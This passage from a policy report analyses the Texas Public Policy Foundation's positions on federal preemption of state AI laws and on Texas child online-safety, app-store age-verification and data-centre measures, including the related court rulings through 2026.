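- It presented both bills as ways to cut "fraud, waste, and abuse" in the spirit of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort. Both do ask officials to look for ways to make government more efficient with AI. But the official estimate for HB 149 was 20 extra state employees.

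TPPF wrote the memo before the bills were final, which may explain some of the loose wording. But most of the errors make the Texas laws look less strict to a reader in Washington than they were.

TPPF was right that the House text would have applied to Texas. *US House committee seeks moratorium on state AI rules*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted an exception for laws that remove legal obstacles to AI or streamline procedures. HB 149's sandbox would probably have qualified, but its bans probably would not have, because they restrict AI systems specifically.

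Congress could have written a moratorium that blocked Colorado's approach and allowed most of Texas's, but TPPF offered no statutory language for one. Its test was whether a state is attempting to align with the president's agenda. That would be hard for a court to apply, and the result could change after every election. A more workable rule would block duties that apply before anyone has done wrong, such as audits and impact assessments, and allow bans on intentional misuse. Most of HB 149 would survive under that rule, but SB 1964 would be at risk unless Congress also exempted the rules a state sets for its own agencies. The rule would also prevent any state from adopting many of the duties that TPPF had recommended in its November 2024 paper.

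Daniel Cochrane, a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, wanted something similar. In an opinion piece for Fox News, he proposed "narrow, targeted limits" on bills modelled on California's and Colorado's, but otherwise wanted to leave states free to act. By contrast, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) and other business associations told Senate leaders in June that they strongly supported the ten-year moratorium, citing more than 1,000 state and local AI bills introduced that year.

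Some Texas Republicans rejected the moratorium altogether. Ted Cruz, who once headed a centre at TPPF, was promoting a Senate version that threatened states with the loss of federal funds. State Senator Angela Paxton called it "federal overreach", according to The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025). She asked Cruz and Senator John Cornyn to remove the provision and not to undo the work Texas had already done, naming TRAIGA in particular. Abbott was more cautious. He signed HB 149 because it was unclear what federal law would end up being, according to his signing message from the Office of the Texas Governor.

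Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025) records that the US Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. According to Texas Scorecard's *US Senate Rejects Proposal Deterring States From Regulating AI*, senators had considered cutting the moratorium from ten years to five and relying on limits to federal funding, but those compromises failed. Paxton had asked for the removal. TPPF got half of what it wanted, because Texas kept its law but California and Colorado remained just as free to regulate.

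### Federal preemption since then

The May 2025 memo is the last TPPF statement on federal preemption that searches found. In November 2025, Paxton and 15 other state senators, nine Republicans and seven Democrats in all, wrote to Cruz and Cornyn opposing a new moratorium, The Texas Tribune reported. Texas Policy Research's *Why Texas Should Welcome a Federal Pause on State AI Laws* took the opposite side. The senators had cited HB 149 as proof that states could regulate AI sensibly, but Texas Policy Research called it "a cautionary example".

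In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump Attempts to Preempt State AI Regulation Through Executive Order* (2025) named TRAIGA among the likely targets, along with laws in Colorado and California. The firm's prediction suggests that the distinction TPPF had drawn in its memo was not obvious to everyone. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override certain state AI laws, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*. In June a Republican and a Democrat in Congress released a draft national framework, the Great American AI Act, which Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, described as the latest attempt at preemption.

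Other free-market groups clearly supported federal preemption. In January 2026, 43 organisations signed Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a letter asking Congress to temporarily override certain state AI laws while it worked on a national framework. The signatories included R Street, NetChoice and eleven state think tanks, among them the James Madison and Pelican institutes. TPPF is not listed as a signatory of this letter either.

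## The record on child safety, chatbots, deepfakes and data centres

TPPF was asking Texas to regulate technology companies before it published its AI paper, and it sought the most regulation on child safety. That record is long enough to judge whether its support for TRAIGA was typical.

### A ban on social media for minors

In 2022 Whiting argued in an article for the Texas Public Policy Foundation that Texas should ban minors from social media. He described children who had died after events that played out online, and noted that states already set age limits for driving, voting, smoking, drinking and making a valid contract. The comparison with contracts fits a free-market outlook best, because anyone who opens an account accepts terms of service. But it supports requiring parental consent at least as well as it supports a ban.

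Representative Jared Patterson, a Republican from north Texas, responded to a TPPF article on these harms in July 2022 by promising a bill, Texas Scorecard reported. He then filed HB 896, which would have required social media users to be at least 18. Sindelar praised him for it, according to The Blaze's *New Texas bill would ban social media for children*. This links a TPPF publication to a bill more directly than anything in the record on TRAIGA. HB 896 did not become law. A similar bill missed a deadline in the last days of the 2025 session, The Texas Tribune (2025) reported.

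Critics challenged both the proposal's evidence and its principle. Techdirt's *The Moral Panic Is Spreading* accepted that some teenagers feel worse after using social media, but saw no basis for calling all social media bad for all teenagers. Patterson revived the idea after Australia barred under-16s, and Texas Policy Research's *Social Media Bans for Minors Are State Control, Not Child Protection* replied that policy must still respect the constitution and parents' authority. The point about parental authority is awkward for TPPF, because a ban also binds parents who have thought about it and want to let their child have an account.

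### HB 18 and online platforms

By 2023 TPPF was arguing for parental control. In testimony to a Senate committee, Whiting (2023) called HB 18 a "parent empowerment bill" and said parents would get "the ultimate say" over their children's accounts. He also testified for SB 417, another child safety bill from that session, and described it as "an important first step".

HB 18, the Securing Children Online through Parental Empowerment Act, took effect on 1 September 2024. It applies mainly to services where users have profiles, post content and interact, and it exempts small businesses. Judge Dana Douglas (2026), in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton*, set out its main requirements:

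- Users must register their age before they create an account.
- Platforms must have a strategy to keep known minors from seeing content that promotes, glorifies or facilitates harms such as suicide, eating disorders, drug abuse, bullying and sexual exploitation.
- Platforms may not show minors targeted advertising without a verified parent's consent, and must try to stop advertisers from targeting them with products that are illegal for minors.
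- Any digital service must verify that its users are adults if more than a third of its content is obscene or legally harmful to minors.

Whiting based his case on individual tragedies and survey figures. He reported that 91 percent of Texans, and 96 percent of parents, thought parents should have to approve accounts that children create. That is good evidence that the bill was popular, but not that it would work. He also cited a 146 percent rise in the suicide rate of 12- to 16-year-olds between 2007 and 2018. The rise coincided with the spread of social media, but he gave no evidence in his testimony to separate the effect of social media from other causes.

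Some opponents came from outside the technology industry. The Texas Legislature's *Witness List* (2023) for the House hearing shows that Texas Values Action, a socially conservative group, opposed the bill along with Meta, YouTube and TechNet. Tom Giovanetti, who runs another free-market think tank in Texas, the Institute for Policy Innovation, objected at a later hearing that checking identity means collecting the kind of data that lawmakers were trying to regulate in other bills. He also predicted that minors would lie about their age and that the law would fail in court, Texas Scorecard reported.

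Whiting partly addressed privacy in his testimony, saying that HB 18 put tight limits on the collection of children's data and let parents see, correct and delete it. Those rights restrict what a company does with the data, but the company still has to collect some information to establish who is a child and who is the parent.

He did not discuss the First Amendment, arguing only that the harms to children online "far outweigh any purported benefits". The plaintiffs who challenged HB 18 gave examples of the benefits. A 16-year-old feared losing access to material about bullying and drug abuse that he used for debate research. A man who posts about his bipolar disorder, partly to encourage teenagers to seek medical help, expected platforms to filter him out. An advertising agency had already declined to pursue a grant for work on protecting children from gun violence. A platform has a reason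 to hide helpful posts along with harmful ones if it can be penalised only for showing the harmful ones.

The courts have not settled the matter. NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, sued in July 2024. A federal judge blocked the filtering requirement a month later. In February 2025, in a second case, he also blocked the advertising rules and the adult age check, but left the duty to register users' ages in force.

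In July 2026 a three-judge Fifth Circuit panel kept the block on filtering, though not on free speech grounds. Douglas wrote that the requirement conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post. The panel would have lifted the other blocks because it held that the students, the advertising agency and the other individual challengers lacked standing to contest the filtering and advertising rules, and that a recent Supreme Court decision had disposed of their challenge to the age check. On 28 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit set the panel's opinion aside and ordered a rehearing before the full court in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* (2026). The district judge's orders should therefore stand until the full court rules.

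### HB 1181 and pornography sites

The Supreme Court decision concerned HB 1181, a 2023 law that requires websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. The ACLU of Texas, which helped challenge the law, argued that adults would have to show a digital ID or other proof of age to see material they have a right to see, regardless of what the rest of the site contained.

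The court upheld the law in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* in June 2025. It applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. According to the ACLU's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton*, the three dissenting justices wanted strict scrutiny because the law burdens adults' access to protected speech based on its content. Texas would then have had to show that no less restrictive method would work. TechFreedom's *Supreme Court Ignores First Amendment, Upholds Age Verification Law* argued that age-verification mandates "infantilize parents" and do not protect children.

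A search found no TPPF statement on HB 1181. Whiting did consider pornography a problem. In his testimony on HB 18, he gave 12 as the average age of first exposure to it, and in undated remarks to a joint legislative committee he thanked lawmakers for protecting children from "certain forms of media". But those thanks are too general to count as an endorsement of HB 1181, and his concern about pornography does not show that he supported the bill.

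### SB 2420 and app stores

SB 2420, the App Store Accountability Act of 2025, moves age checks from individual apps to app stores. A store must verify the age of anyone in Texas who opens an account, and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app or buys something in it. Developers must rate their apps by age and tell the store about significant changes, such as a new way to spend money.

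Greyson Gee, a policy analyst in TPPF's technology campaign, testified for the foundation in support of SB 2420 at a Senate hearing on 31 March (Gee, 2025, *TPPF's Greyson Gee Testifies in support of SB 2420*). After the House passed the bill, Dunmoyer called the vote "a watershed moment" and said nearly 80 percent of Texas parents supported the reform (Texas Public Policy Foundation, *TPPF Applauds Passage of SB 2420, the App Store Accountability Act*). Gee said "Big Tech has set the rules" for too long and that the bill gave that power to families. TPPF also wanted more accurate ratings, because apps rated safe for children can contain lewd or harmful material.

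NetChoice and R Street, which had both criticised TRAIGA, also opposed SB 2420. Testifying for NetChoice, Cleland (2025), in *Testimony in Opposition*, told the Senate committee that the bill would "almost certainly" violate the First Amendment, and objected to the civil liability it created for stores and developers. After the legislature passed the bill, Withrow asked for a veto in *R Street Letter to Governor Abbott in Opposition to SB 2420*, but Abbott signed the bill.

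The dispute over SB 2420 is largely about whether an app store resembles a bookshop. If it does, the law is like making every customer prove their age at the door and making a 17-year-old get permission for each book. CCIA (2026) takes roughly this view, describing the law as government control over protected speech and access to lawful information. Judge Robert Pitman ruled that the law was probably unconstitutional and blocked it in December 2025, before it took effect.

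The Fifth Circuit saw an ordinary shop. Its order of 4 June 2026, reproduced in the *Appendix to Emergency Application for Vacatur* (2026), reasoned that an app listing proposes a commercial transaction even when the app is free, because users pay with their data. The Constitution gives commercial speech less protection, so Texas had to show only a "reasonable fit" between its method and its aim, and the judges thought age checks and parental consent probably passed. They also thought Pitman had gone too far by blocking enforcement against everyone and not only against the parties who sued. (One of the three judges agreed with the result but did not join the reasoning.)

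The idea that data are a form of payment would suit TPPF, which had already described personal data as something people own. But the order is a forecast of who will win, not a final judgment. The Supreme Court declined to intervene on 6 July 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Supreme Court won't block Texas from enforcing law requiring age verification* (2026), so Texas can enforce SB 2420 while the case continues. CCIA expected an expedited hearing in August, and a search found no later ruling.

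Privacy remains the harder objection for TPPF because it campaigned for a data privacy law. In August 2026, Texas Policy Research told a House committee in its *Written Testimony on Social Media's Impact on Youth Health and Well-Being* (2026) that a system cannot confirm someone's age without collecting, matching or inferring information tied to identity. Using an outside verification company concentrates that data in fewer hands, where it can be hacked or subpoenaed. SB 2420, however, requires stores to collect as little as necessary and to encrypt what they transmit. TPPF could cite those provisions, but its statement on the bill's passage discussed parents' power over companies, not the risk of a breach.

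### Abuse images, deepfakes and chatbots

TPPF's general position on AI-made child sexual abuse material is clear from the 2024 paper and its support for HB 149. The research for this report did not cover TPPF's statements on the separate 2025 Texas bills on abuse images and deepfakes, or on companion chatbots (programs that simulate a friend or partner). TPPF may have backed those bills or testified about chatbots at the 2026 interim hearings.

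The federal CHATBOT Act would be an obvious bill for TPPF to support. Introduced by Senator Cruz and Brian Schatz, a Democrat, it would require parental consent and family accounts for children who use chatbots, turn on protections by default, and restrict advertising aimed at minors. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Statements of Support for CHATBOT Act* includes two groups that supported HB 18 alongside Whiting in 2023, David's Legacy Foundation and Talk More. Tech Less. TPPF is not on the list. Its absence does not show opposition, since the list is not a complete record of the bill's supporters, and one of the entries praises a different bill.

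Texas Policy Research gave lawmakers much more cautious advice. In testimony on the effects of social media and AI on young people, it acknowledged real problems, including online exploitation and addictive design. But it warned against "one-size-fits-all mandates" and argued that the attorney general can already use consumer protection law against companies that misrepresent how safe their products are. It said that before passing anything new, the legislature should find out what HB 18 and SB 2420 have achieved, what sensitive data they have caused companies to collect, and where those data are now.

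Whiting and Dunmoyer respond to the argument that existing law is enough by saying that it leaves liability unclear. This is a fair point about AI, where a developer and a deployer may each blame the other. But it does not answer the request for evidence, which is stronger now that Texas has laws in force to study. A lawmaker drafting a chatbot bill for 2027 could learn a good deal from a year of app store age checks.

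### Data centres

In August 2026 Attorney General Ken Paxton, then the Republican candidate for the US Senate, promised to make companies criminally liable if their data centres power chatbots that endanger children. Habashy (2026), in *Ken Paxton releases data center platform*, reported that Texas had 335 data centres and more than 248 on the way. In a June poll, a majority of Texans opposed building them in their communities. Residents complained about noise, water use and electricity bills.

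In November 2025, Governor Abbott welcomed a Google investment and called Texas "the epicenter of AI development". But by July 2026 he wanted to bar AI data centres from rural neighbourhoods and end their tax break, as the Daily Signal reported in *Abbott Demands Ban on AI Data Centers in Rural Texas* (2026). He also said they must supply their own power, use their own water and reduce the cost of electricity for residents. Paxton supported the rural ban and the repeal of the tax break, although he had voted for the break in 2013. Habashy reported that the state comptroller expects the tax break to cost $3.2 billion over the next two years.

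This report also does not establish TPPF's view of these proposals, its position on SB 6 (the 2025 law on very large electricity users), or its analysis of AI demand on the grid run by ERCOT, the Texas grid operator. The research did not include TPPF's energy publications, so the lack of quotations does not mean TPPF has said nothing on these subjects.

Its principles don't point to a single answer either. A free-market group can easily support repealing a tax break for one industry, or making companies pay for the power lines they need. A rural ban is much harder to reconcile with property rights, because it would stop a landowner from selling to a willing buyer. TPPF has long preferred fossil-fuel plants and others that can run on demand, but that preference mainly concerns how to power data centres, not whether the state should restrict them. A group with that preference could welcome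 data centres as customers for new gas plants, or want them to wait until the plants are built.

### Where the positions fit and where they conflict

TPPF has been largely consistent on technology. It wants companies to tell people what they are doing and to get permission, from parents where children are involved, and it is willing to act before Congress does. In 2023, Whiting called the federal law on children's online privacy "weak, outdated, and poorly enforced," and he made a similar case on AI a year later.

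The child safety laws are much closer to the 2024 AI paper and HB 1709 than to HB 149, the AI law that Texas passed. HB 18 requires platforms to plan ahead to prevent harm, and SB 2420 requires app stores and developers to act before a child can download anything. HB 149 requires few such precautions. Yet in the spring of 2025 TPPF praised both HB 149's light touch and SB 2420's new duties, while criticising other states in its preemption memo for burdensome rules that apply before deployment.

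The view that children, unlike adults, cannot look after themselves in a market would reconcile some of these positions, but not the 2024 paper's call for impact assessments and appeals to protect adults applying for jobs and loans. Whiting's comparison with contracts suggests this view, and many free-market thinkers would accept it.

TPPF has also opposed private lawsuits less consistently than its work on AI suggests. The enacted HB 18 lets parents seek an injunction, but not damages, if a violation affects their child. That is a private right to sue, which TPPF opposed for AI. Whiting's testimony did not discuss enforcement, so it is unclear whether he saw this as an acceptable exception or gave it less weight than the rest of the bill.

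The sharpest conflict is over parental consent. Under SB 2420, a 16-year-old can download a social media app if her parents consent. HB 896, the ban that Sindelar praised, would have made no exception for parental consent.
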